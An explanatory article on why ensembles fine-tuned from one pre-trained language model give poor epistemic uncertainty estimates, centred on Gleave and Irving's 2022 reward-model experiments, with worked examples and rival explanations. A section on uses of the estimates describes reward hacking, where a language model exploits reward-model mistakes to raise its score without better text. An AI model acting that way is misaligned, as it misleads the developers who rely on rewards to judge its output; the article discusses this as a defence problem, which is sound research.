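# Why ensembles fine-tuned from one pre-trained language model may give poor epistemic uncertainty estimates

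## Ensembles, fine-tuning and the two kinds of uncertainty

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that perform the same task. Averaging the members' predictions usually gives a more accurate answer than relying on one member, but the differences between the predictions are useful too. If three members give three different probabilities for the same event, at least two are wrong. Engineers therefore treat disagreement as a warning that the averaged answer may be unreliable.

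Developers usually make language models in two stages. In pre-training, they train a network on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples for one task, such as judging which of two summaries is better. Because pre-training is the expensive stage, it is cheaper to build an ensemble by fine-tuning several copies of one pre-trained model, which gives a fine-tuned ensemble. A pre-train ensemble costs far more because each member starts from its own separately pre-trained model.

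Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement among the members of a fine-tuned ensemble correlated only weakly with the ensemble's errors. They suspected, but did not test, that this was because the members all started from the same pre-trained model.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and no further data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the second.

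Judging summaries involves both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two summaries of a forum post are equally accurate, one terse and one fuller, and half of all readers prefer each. The best possible prediction is 50%, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because another thousand votes would not change it. Now suppose the post is about an obscure tax rule and one summary reports the outcome backwards, so nearly every careful reader rejects it. A model trained on few such posts may also predict 50%, but its uncertainty is epistemic because training on more comparisons of that sort would change its prediction.

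*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the inputs. For example, if the model also received the reader's identity, some of the 50/50 split between terse and fuller summaries would become predictable.

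Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which comes from estimating the best model in a given class from limited data, and model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the class contains a good enough model. If the members of an ensemble share one architecture and one training method, they all come from one class, so their disagreement measures at best approximation uncertainty.

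### Why disagreement can stand for epistemic uncertainty

The standard method is the deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It starts several networks of the same architecture from different random weights, trains each on the whole dataset in a different random order, and averages their predicted probabilities. The recommended default is five members. In the paper's experiments, results were worse when each member was trained on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

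Every member is trained to fit the same data, so the members make similar predictions on inputs close to that data. Further away, the training doesn't force them to agree, and their predictions differ because of their random starts. A coin flip, by contrast, produces no disagreement once there is enough data, because every member converges on 50%. An ideal Bayesian learner would keep every setting of the network's parameters that is plausible given the data, and weight each by its plausibility. Nobody can do that exactly for a large network, so an ensemble approximates the full set with a handful of trained members.

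Disagreement among ensemble members is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if the members are a representative sample of the models that fit the data. If something other than the data makes the members similar, their disagreement will underestimate the uncertainty.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of a dataset and split the resulting uncertainty into a part due to the data and a part due to randomness in training, such as starting weights and data order. Training randomness, which is the part an ordinary deep ensemble captures, accounted for more of the uncertainty across their classification tasks. They did not compare shared with separate pre-training, so the 2022 conjecture remains open, but their results suggest that removing training randomness could make an ensemble's uncertainty estimates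 considerably worse.

### The entropy decomposition

A common way to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy. For a yes-or-no question with predicted probability p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. For an ensemble,

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

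The left-hand side stands for total uncertainty, the average member entropy for aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement for epistemic uncertainty. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used the disagreement term to choose training examples. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied the full split to neural networks.

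Take three members that predict the probability that readers will prefer the first of two summaries:

| | Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Input B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.354 |

For input B, h(0.1) and h(0.9) are both 0.469, so the average member entropy is (0.469 + 1 + 0.469) / 3 = 0.646. The pooled prediction is 50% for both inputs, so it alone cannot distinguish them.

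Many experiments use the variance of the members' predictions instead. A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.5 has variance 0.25, which for input B divides into 0.143 within members and 0.107 between them. The two measures can order inputs differently. Predictions of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 have the same variance as 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, but the entropy measure gives 0.005 bits of disagreement for the first set and 0.014 for the second. This is because, as Jain and Bates derive, the entropy measure with plenty of data is roughly the variance divided by 2p(1 − p), so the same variance gives a larger value when the outcome is nearly certain.

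*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that neither the terms of this decomposition nor their sum is suitable for evaluating predictive uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a failure that occurs when members spread their probability over many classes in different ways. Every member's entropy is then high, and the disagreement term stays small even though the predictions differ.

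A simpler and more important problem here is that the formula can count epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. For input A, it gives the same result whether all three members give 0.5 because readers are evenly split or because none of the members has trained on enough posts about tax rules.

### Reward models and the stray constant

A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons to score how good a text is. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two rewards into a probability:

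P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible. Under this formula, only the human choice is random. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore concludes that uncertainty about the reward itself is purely epistemic.

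Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so ensemble members can assign different rewards and still make the same predictions. Suppose one member scores two summaries 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both predict a 73% chance that the first summary is preferred, and both fit the data equally well. Their rewards for the first summary differ by 5 points, but they don't disagree about which summary is better or by how much. Taking the lower of the two rewards as a cautious estimate would select the same member every time. Subtracting a fixed number for each member would not fix this, because the offset between members can vary from prompt to prompt.

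*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) removes the constant during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. In the example, both members' rewards would move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would vanish. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as crucial but often missed. Gleave and Irving avoided the issue by measuring variance in the preference probabilities, where the constant cancels.

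### Building a fine-tuned ensemble

Gleave and Irving's recipe is typical. For each member:

1. Copy all the weights of the pre-trained model.
2. Replace the final layer, which predicted the next word or word fragment, with a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs a single reward.
3. For each comparison in the dataset, draw a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and keep it for the whole of training.
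4. Train the entire network on the weighted comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Because of the random weights, each member trains on about half the comparisons and shares about half of its data with any other member. Eisenstein and colleagues change only the random seed of fine-tuning. Other versions use less compute by keeping the pre-trained network fixed and training several small output heads on top of it.

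| | Deep ensemble from scratch | Fine-tuned ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | same | same |
| Starting weights of the final layer | different | different |
| Starting weights of all other layers | different | identical |
| Pre-training text | none | identical |
| Task data | same examples, different order | same pool, different order or weights |

Almost all of a new member's starting weights are copied from the pre-trained model. The linear layer that differs between members has one output, so it needs just one weight for each feature it receives, plus perhaps a constant, while Gleave and Irving's main model had 417 million parameters. Step 4 updates the whole network, so the members finish with different weights in every layer, but how far apart they move has to be measured.

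### Calibration and ranking

An uncertainty estimate can be judged on calibration and on ranking, which are easy to confuse. An ensemble is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. An ensemble ranks inputs well if its members disagree more on the inputs where the ensemble is more wrong. A common measure of this is the Spearman correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 when both put the inputs in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

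An ensemble can be calibrated and still fail at ranking. Consider 200 pairs of summaries, for all of which the pooled prediction is 0.7:

| Pairs | True share of readers who prefer the first summary | Members' predictions | Error of the average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

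With one vote per pair, readers choose the first summary in about 70 + 45 + 25 = 140 of the 200 pairs, or 70%, so calibration is perfect. But the members disagree only on the pairs where their average is exactly right, so anyone who trusted the pairs with the least disagreement would pick the wrong half of the data.

Calibration is an average over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Gleave and Irving observed good calibration in a reward model, but this is no evidence that disagreement within the ensemble is informative. It is also harder to measure how well a model ranks pairs by uncertainty. A single vote is not enough to tell whether the true share of people who prefer one response is 0.5 or 0.9, so a direct test needs many votes per pair, or artificial labels with known probabilities.

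### What the estimates are for

One use is active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 human comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work. Houlsby and colleagues' rule selects the pairs on which the ensemble members disagree most, so it would send input B to the labellers and skip input A. Choosing the pairs where the pooled prediction is closest to 50% would also select pairs on which readers are evenly split, and labelling those teaches the model little. Active learning of this kind depends on how the ensemble ranks pairs, so an ensemble whose disagreement has no relation to its errors chooses no better than chance, however well calibrated it is.

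The other use is protection against reward hacking. Developers use reward models to improve language models, either by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, or by reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-reward text. Both methods search for high scores, some of which are mistakes by the reward model. Reward hacking is the exploitation of these mistakes, which raises the reward without improving the text. Reinforcement learning adds to the danger because it moves the text being scored away from the examples in the reward model's training data. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. This limits the damage but does not correct the reward model, and it also holds back real improvements.

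An ensemble allows a more targeted defence by discounting rewards that differ widely between members. Eisenstein and colleagues tested several ways to do this, including subtracting the standard deviation of the members' rewards from their mean. Suppose three members score one response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 5.0, 0.5 and 1.5. The second response has the higher mean, 2.3 against 2.0, because of one high score. Subtracting the standard deviation reduces the second response's reward to 0.4 and the first's to 1.9.

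The discount does not help when every member makes the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues report an example from a dialogue task in which all the reward models in the ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user.

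## The 2022 experiment on reward models

The claim that fine-tuned ensembles give poor uncertainty estimates goes back to a short paper that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving posted in March 2022. Gleave, of UC Berkeley, did the work as an intern at DeepMind, where Irving was a researcher. They wanted a reward model that could identify the comparisons most worth sending to human labellers. They first used an ensemble to select its own training data, but this worked no better than selecting at random. They then measured how well disagreement among the ensemble's members tracked error.

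### Models and data

The pre-trained models were small models from the same family as Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. All were trained on C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages. Gleave and Irving turned them into reward models with the recipe above, so the members of an ensemble could differ only because their final layers started from different random weights and because the comparison weights of 0 or 2 gave them different halves of the data.

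The comparisons came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020). Each consists of a document, two machine-written summaries and one person's choice between them. The experiment used 92,858 comparisons about Reddit posts for training, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284, about news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, tested the reward models on unfamiliar material.

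Even with all the training data, the 417M model agreed with the human choice on only 61.8% of the Reddit test comparisons, and the 1.3B model on 64.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) put typical agreement between human labellers on this kind of task at 60% to 75%. Much of the uncertainty in this dataset is therefore aleatoric, which makes epistemic uncertainty hard to detect.

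### Letting the ensemble choose its data

Gleave and Irving used the 417M model for the active-learning test. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from the training set, without their labels, and chose one. It then received the human label for that comparison and trained on it. This continued until it had 4,096 labels. Later passes reused the same labels in a new order.

They tried three rules for choosing among the 16 candidates:

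- Uncertainty sampling takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- Maximum variance takes the comparison on which the members' probabilities differ most.
- Thompson sampling picks one member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.

The rules can make quite different choices. Suppose three of the candidates look like this:

| Candidate | Members' probabilities that the first summary wins | Average | Variance | Highest reward from the randomly picked member | Rule that chooses it |
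| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | Uncertainty sampling |
| Q | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.042 | 1.4 | Maximum variance |
| R | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.2 | Thompson sampling |

None of the rules significantly outperformed random choice with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels, on either the news articles or the Reddit posts.

Gleave and Irving explained the result for uncertainty sampling by pointing out that the rule also picks comparisons on which readers are evenly split. This matters little in many datasets, because the aleatoric uncertainty is about the same for every example, but in theirs it varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

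The failure of maximum variance is more surprising, because that rule is meant to ignore comparisons on which readers are evenly split. Thompson sampling is a weaker test of disagreement because it was developed for problems where the aim is to find the best option. It therefore favours comparisons that contain a high-scoring summary, and the ensemble members may already agree about those.

The test could have missed a small benefit. Gleave and Irving ran each method with five random seeds, and such runs are noisy. With the full training set, the 95% interval for the 417M model's accuracy was plus or minus 3 percentage points. They also point out that the algorithm could only choose among existing pairs of summaries. New pairs written for it might have been more informative.

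Active learning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The rule that uses the estimates to choose comparisons may be bad, or all the comparisons in the pool may be about equally informative, so that no rule could do much better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving needed to check the estimates directly to distinguish between these possibilities.

### The oracle labeller

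Checking the estimates requires the true probability that people prefer one summary to the other, and a single human vote doesn't reveal it. Gleave and Irving got around this by replacing the people with a model, which they called an oracle:

1. Train one reward model on the full set of human comparisons. This is the oracle.
2. Treat the oracle's probabilities as the truth. If it gives the first summary a 0.8 chance of winning, draw an artificial label that favours the first summary with probability 0.8.
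3. Train an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons, using the artificial labels.
4. For each comparison in a test set, compute the ensemble's error and the variance between its members' probabilities.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between error and variance.

The labels are still random, as human choices are, but the experimenter now knows exactly how random each one is.

For the error they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the oracle's probability is q and the ensemble's is p, the divergence from the oracle in bits is

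KL = q log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The error is zero when the ensemble and the oracle agree. If the ensemble predicts 0.6, the error is 0.03 bits when the oracle's probability is 0.7, and 0.33 bits when it is 0.9. If disagreement between the ensemble's members were a useful indicator of error, the variance of their predictions would be higher in the second case.

The Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was low in every setting. It rose from 0.25 with 3 ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, and it also rose modestly with model size. Gleave and Irving square 0.36 and conclude that disagreement explains at most 13% of the variance in error. Strictly, this figure applies to the variance in the ranking of errors, because Spearman correlation uses ranks.

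If disagreement and error roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two comparisons picked at random, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time. With 3 members this happens about 58% of the time, and with useless estimates it would happen 50% of the time.

The 62% is hard to judge because even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach 100%. Such an estimate gives the typical size of an error, and actual errors vary around that. If errors are normally distributed and the typical error on one comparison is twice that on another, the first comparison will have the larger actual error only about 70% of the time. The 0.36 should therefore be compared with what a better ensemble would score on the same test, but Gleave and Irving had no such ensemble. Their estimates were clearly better than chance, but the experiment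 doesn't show how much they could have been improved.

The averaged predictions were still well calibrated against the human labels, and calibration improved with larger models and larger training sets. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2022 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked Irving how both this result and the weak correlation could be true. Irving replied that calibration concerns total uncertainty, whereas the weak correlation concerns only the epistemic part: "we are calibrated overall, but we've failed to do the separation."

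### Errors missing from the oracle test

The oracle is also a reward model, but Gleave and Irving do not name the pre-trained model it was built from or give its size. They describe only one family of pre-trained models, all trained on C4, so the oracle very probably came from that family and may even have started from the same weights as the ensemble members.

If it did, the test leaves out the errors that matter most for their conjecture. In the earlier example, one of two summaries of a post about an obscure tax rule reports the outcome backwards. Suppose 95% of careful readers would reject that summary, but the pre-trained model represents tax law so poorly that fine-tuning on these comparisons can't reveal the difference. The oracle and every ensemble member then give 50%. The measured error and the variance are both zero, so the comparison counts in the ensemble's favour, as a case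 where it was confident and, by the oracle's standard, right. Measured against the readers, the ensemble's error would be 0.71 bits, even though its members agree.

The test mostly measures the gap between a model trained on some of the comparisons and a similar model trained on all of them, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call approximation uncertainty. An oracle with the same starting point as the ensemble cannot reveal model uncertainty. The correlation of 0.36 is therefore probably too high, because counting the errors that the ensemble and the oracle share would tend to lower it. An oracle built on a different model from the same family would expose some of these errors, but gaps in C4 would still affect both the ensemble and the oracle.

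The same difficulty arises when one reward model is used to check another. Eisenstein and colleagues give the example of Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one to improve a language model and the other to measure the result. Both reward models were built on base models pre-trained on the same data, so a mistake from that data could appear in both and go undetected.

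### Rival explanations

Shared pre-training is only one possible reason for the disappointing results, and some of the others have evidence behind them.

#### The selection rule

Maximum variance scores each comparison separately, so it can select many redundant ones. Melo and colleagues studied this on the same Reddit comparisons, with the same training, validation and test sets. They kept a pre-trained language model fixed and trained an ensemble of small networks on top of it. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement alone again did no better than random choice, with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Only about 70% of the posts in each batch chosen this way were distinct. When they added a term that favoured posts unlike those already chosen, they needed about a third fewer labels than with random choice.

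This success suggests that the Reddit comparisons are not all equally informative, since a better rule selected more useful ones. It also means that a failure of active learning is weak evidence of bad uncertainty estimates. On the news articles, Melo and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement alone beat random choice, even though their ensemble members shared an entire frozen language model.

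Redundancy probably explains less of Gleave and Irving's results. Their algorithm chose from 16 random candidates at a time, which would have spread out its choices somewhat. The selection rule also cannot explain the low correlation in the oracle test, because that test involved no selection.

#### The dataset

Active learning helps less when labels are noisy. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, worked out how much less for logistic regression, a simple classifier that also turns a score into a probability with the function σ. They define data efficiency as the number of labels that random choice needs to reach some error rate, divided by the number that uncertainty sampling needs. With plenty of data, and under certain assumptions about its distribution, this lies between

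1 / (4 × error) and 1 / (2 × error),

where the error is the share of cases that the best possible classifier of that kind still gets wrong. The reasoning is that a classifier with few errors is already sure about most examples, so random choice wastes labels on them. When the classifier is unsure about nearly everything, there is little waste to avoid. Across 21 real datasets, data efficiency and the inverse of the error had a correlation of 0.79.

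The 417M model was wrong on about 38% of the Reddit test comparisons, which puts the upper limit at 1 / (2 × 0.38), or about 1.3. Uncertainty sampling might have saved about a quarter of the labels at best, and five noisy runs could easily hide that saving. The formula doesn't cover ensembles or large networks, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that random choice would have been hard to beat on this dataset even with good uncertainty estimates.

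*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent advantage for active selection over random choice. The study trained language models directly on preferences between their own responses, then measured how often judges preferred the trained model's responses. The selection method used the uncertainty of a single model, so similarity between ensemble members cannot explain the result. The paper suggests that a pre-trained model already needs so little adjustment that almost any sample of its responses will do. If so, pre-training can remove the advantage of active learning without harming the uncertainty estimates, because it leaves less for a careful choice of data to add. The study tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

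Gleave and Irving list their use of a single task as one of the main limitations of their work. They suggest finding an upper bound on what active learning could achieve on that task, for example by repeatedly adding whichever comparison most improves accuracy on held-out data.

#### Too few members

Since the correlation was still rising at 42 members, Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. There is a reason to doubt it. A variance computed from a few members is a noisy estimate of the variance that an unlimited number of them would have. If the members' predictions are roughly normally distributed, its relative standard error is √(2 / (n − 1)) for n members:

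| Members | Relative standard error of the variance |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% |
| 42 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4% |

Most of this noise is gone with 42 members, so removing it can explain much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36, but removing the rest would add little. Thousands of members that all started from the same weights would show very precisely how much such members disagree, but would not reveal an error they all share.

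#### Too little variety in the data

Gleave and Irving also trained ensembles without the random weights of 0 and 2, so that every member saw all the comparisons. The correlation tended to be slightly higher with the random weights, but the 95% intervals overlapped, and the pattern was similar for all three model sizes. Giving each member a different half of the data therefore made little measurable difference. One would expect this if the shared starting weights largely determine what the members learn, but it would also happen if half the comparisons were enough to teach a member most of what it could learn from all of them.

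### The contrast with reward models trained from scratch

One reason to suspect pre-training is that ensembles had worked before without it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips. Their reward model was an ensemble of three small networks trained from scratch, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. To choose which pairs to show people, they drew ten times as many as they needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions had the highest variance. This is nearly the same as the maximum variance rule in the 2022 experiment.

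According to Gleave and Irving, the method improved sample efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks. Because of this success, they doubt that the selection rule alone caused their own experiment to fail. They also use it to contrast training from scratch with fine-tuning.

Christiano and colleagues were more guarded, calling the rule a crude approximation and reporting that in some tasks it made performance worse than choosing clips at random. A year later, Ibarz, Leike, Irving and colleagues (2018) dropped the rule in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They chose clips at random because the ensemble's estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed training. Their reward networks had no language pre-training either, so an ensemble can fail at active learning without such pre-training.

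The 2017 and 2022 experiments also differ in much more than pre-training. When Christiano and colleagues compared their rule with random choice, the labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so there was no aleatoric uncertainty except in ties. The agents were also still learning, so they kept producing behaviour that was new to the reward model, and disagreement ought to be most useful on unfamiliar inputs. In the 2022 experiment, the summary comparisons had noisy human labels and came from a fixed pool. Either difference could explain why the same rule worked in one case and failed in the other.

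### The conjecture

Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pre-training was making the uncertainty estimates poor. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pre-training, but ensemble members that stay close to the same model also stay close to each other. If so, the same closeness that reduces the need for labels also harms the uncertainty estimates, and better fine-tuning data would not fix them. Gleave and Irving concluded that developers might have to pre-train several models, perhaps smaller ones, or build uncertainty into pre-training in some other way.

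Testing whether a shared pre-trained model causes poor uncertainty estimates would require two ensembles with the same number of members and the same architecture, trained on the same comparisons. The members of one would start from a single pre-trained model, and the members of the other from separately pre-trained models. Gleave and Irving tested only the first kind, so they could not establish the cause. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the two kinds the following year.

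In the AXRP interview, Irving called the paper a partial negative result and one of the team's first attempts at the problem. Asked why ensembles had failed here when they work elsewhere, Irving said the experiment was "a bit confounded by starting with the same model" but was not confident that this was the only reason. Irving also recalled that the two of them had taken a while to work out the right technical definitions for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which left less time to make the methods work.

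## How fine-tuned copies stay alike in weights and features

Researchers have often tested whether fine-tuned copies of one model stay as close to each other as Gleave and Irving supposed. They compared the copies' weights, their internal features, and the loss of models whose weights lie between those of the copies. Few of these experiments compared the copies' disagreement with their error, so they give only indirect evidence about the quality of uncertainty estimates.

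### Why the copies start and stay close

For each input, the pre-trained part of a network computes a list of numbers called features, and the final layer, or head, combines them into an output. The ensemble's members start with identical features and different random heads. Three things limit how far apart fine-tuning can drive them. The pre-trained features are already useful, so a new head can remove much of the error by weighting them well, which leaves less for the other layers to correct. Developers also use small learning rates and few passes over the data, partly to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. Finally, the members train on the same or overlapping examples, so many of their updates point the same way.

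Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights by comparing eight current language models, of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Nearly every weight matrix had changed, but the average change was between 0.6% and 15.6% of the size of the original weights. Two copies that each move 5% away from the same original can be at most 10% apart.

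### A random head on fixed features

The effect on disagreement is easiest to work out when a developer keeps the pre-trained layers fixed and trains only the head. Write φ(x) for the features of input x and w for the weights of the head, so the prediction is w·φ(x). Gradient descent adjusts w to reduce the squared loss on training examples x₁ to xₙ with targets y₁ to yₙ:

½ Σ (w·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Suppose the head can fit these examples exactly.

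1. The gradient of the loss is Σ (w·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ(xᵢ), which is a weighted sum of the training features. Every update therefore moves w within their span, the set of all vectors that one can make by scaling and adding the training features.
2. Split the starting weights w₀ into a part inside the span and a part at right angles to it. Training never changes the part outside.
3. The data determine the part inside. If two heads both fit every example, their difference is at right angles to every training feature, so their parts inside the span must be the same. Call this common part w*.
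4. Write φ⊥(x) for the part of φ(x) outside the span. The trained member predicts w*·φ(x) + w₀·φ⊥(x).

The term with w* is the same for every member. If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the variance of the members' predictions is

s² × ‖φ⊥(x)‖²,

the initial variance times the squared length of the part of φ(x) that the training features do not cover.

Take a reward model with three features: the length of a summary, its overlap with the post, and its amount of legal vocabulary. The training examples vary in length and overlap but contain no legal vocabulary. With s² = 1:

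| Summary | Features | Part outside the span | Variance of the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary post | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Tax post, correct | (2, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | 9 |
| Tax post, outcome reported backwards | (2, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | 9 |

The members disagree about the rewards of both tax summaries, which correctly indicates that legal vocabulary is unfamiliar. But no feature records who won the tax dispute, so each member gives the true and the false summary the same reward. All members therefore agree that 50% of readers will prefer each summary. Adding legal posts to the training data would make the uncertainty estimate worse in one respect. The span would then cover the third feature and the variance of the rewards would fall to zero, even though the false summary would still score as well as the true one.

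Disagreement between random heads can therefore reveal unfamiliar features, but never information that the features omit. Training each member on a different half of the data would add some disagreement, because the halves differ in span and noise, but it still would not separate the two tax summaries.

Real reward models differ from this case because their labels are noisy and they usually have many more comparisons than features, so no head fits the data exactly. Under squared loss, gradient descent then approaches the best-fitting head at a different speed in each direction. After t steps, the share of the initial variance that remains in a direction is (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ, where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the training features extend in that direction. After 200 steps, this is 2% for a well-covered direction with ηλ = 0.01, and 96% for a rare one with ηλ = 0.0001. Short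 training thus preserves disagreement about rare features as well as about entirely new ones. Reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula instead of squared loss, which changes the speeds, but the updates still stay within the span of the differences between the two responses' features in the training comparisons.

### Training every layer

Gleave and Irving trained the whole network, so the features could change. As long as the weights move only a little, a first-order expansion around the starting point describes the result. Let θ₀ be the pre-trained weights, θ the fine-tuned ones and φ₀(x) the original features. Let J(x) be the table of how much each feature of x would change for a small change in each weight. Then

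prediction ≈ w·φ₀(x) + w₀·J(x)(θ − θ₀).

The term w·φ₀(x) matches the fixed-feature case. The other term lets training separate inputs that have the same original features. For example, an earlier layer might encode whether the taxpayer won even though the final features lose that information. J(x) would then differ between the true and the false summary, and fine-tuning could make the output reflect that difference.

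The random head also has more effect here because it appears in the second term as w₀, so each member's lower layers start learning in a somewhat different direction. But J(x) is the same for all members, because it depends only on the pre-trained weights and the input.

This weakens the conclusion from the fixed-feature case. Two different texts differ at least in the network's input layer, so full fine-tuning can nearly always teach the model to tell them apart if the training data contain both. But the effect of a small update on the model's output for a new post about tax law still depends on how the pre-trained model represents tax law. If it represents tax law poorly, all the ensemble members are likely to generalise poorly. They could avoid this if fine-tuning moved their weights far enough that the expansion no longer held and they developed features of their own.

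### Features and weights in image models

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) made the best-known comparison, using image classifiers. They pre-trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then fine-tuned copies on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches, with 50,000 training images for each task, and trained other copies from random weights on the same tasks.

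To compare two networks' features, they used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether images with similar features in one network also have similar features in the other. The score is 1 if the two sets of features are identical apart from rotation and scaling, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Pair of networks | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
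| X-rays, both fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| X-rays, both from scratch | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Clip art, both fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Clip art, both from scratch | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The fine-tuned pairs were far more alike in every layer. The standout score of 0.82 was for the first layer on one task, but the same layer scored only 0.19 on clip art. Similarity was low on both tasks in layer 4, whose features go to the head.

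On photographs, the weights of two fine-tuned networks were 193 apart, while those of two networks trained from scratch were 815 apart. On X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, so fine-tuned copies are not always much closer than separately trained networks.

### The interpolation test

Neyshabur and colleagues also tested whether the networks lay in the same basin. The test takes two trained networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, builds a series of new networks with weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B for λ between 0 and 1, and measures the loss L of each. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the barrier between them:

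barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½ (L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

A barrier near zero means that the loss stays low along the whole straight line, which suggests that both networks lie in one basin.

There is no general reason to expect that averaging the weights of two working networks will give another working network. For example, a tiny network A might have two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unit 1 receives x, unit 2 receives −x, and the network outputs unit 1 minus unit 2, which always equals x. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. Averaging the weights of A and B makes both units receive (x − x)/2 = 0, so the output is zero for every input.

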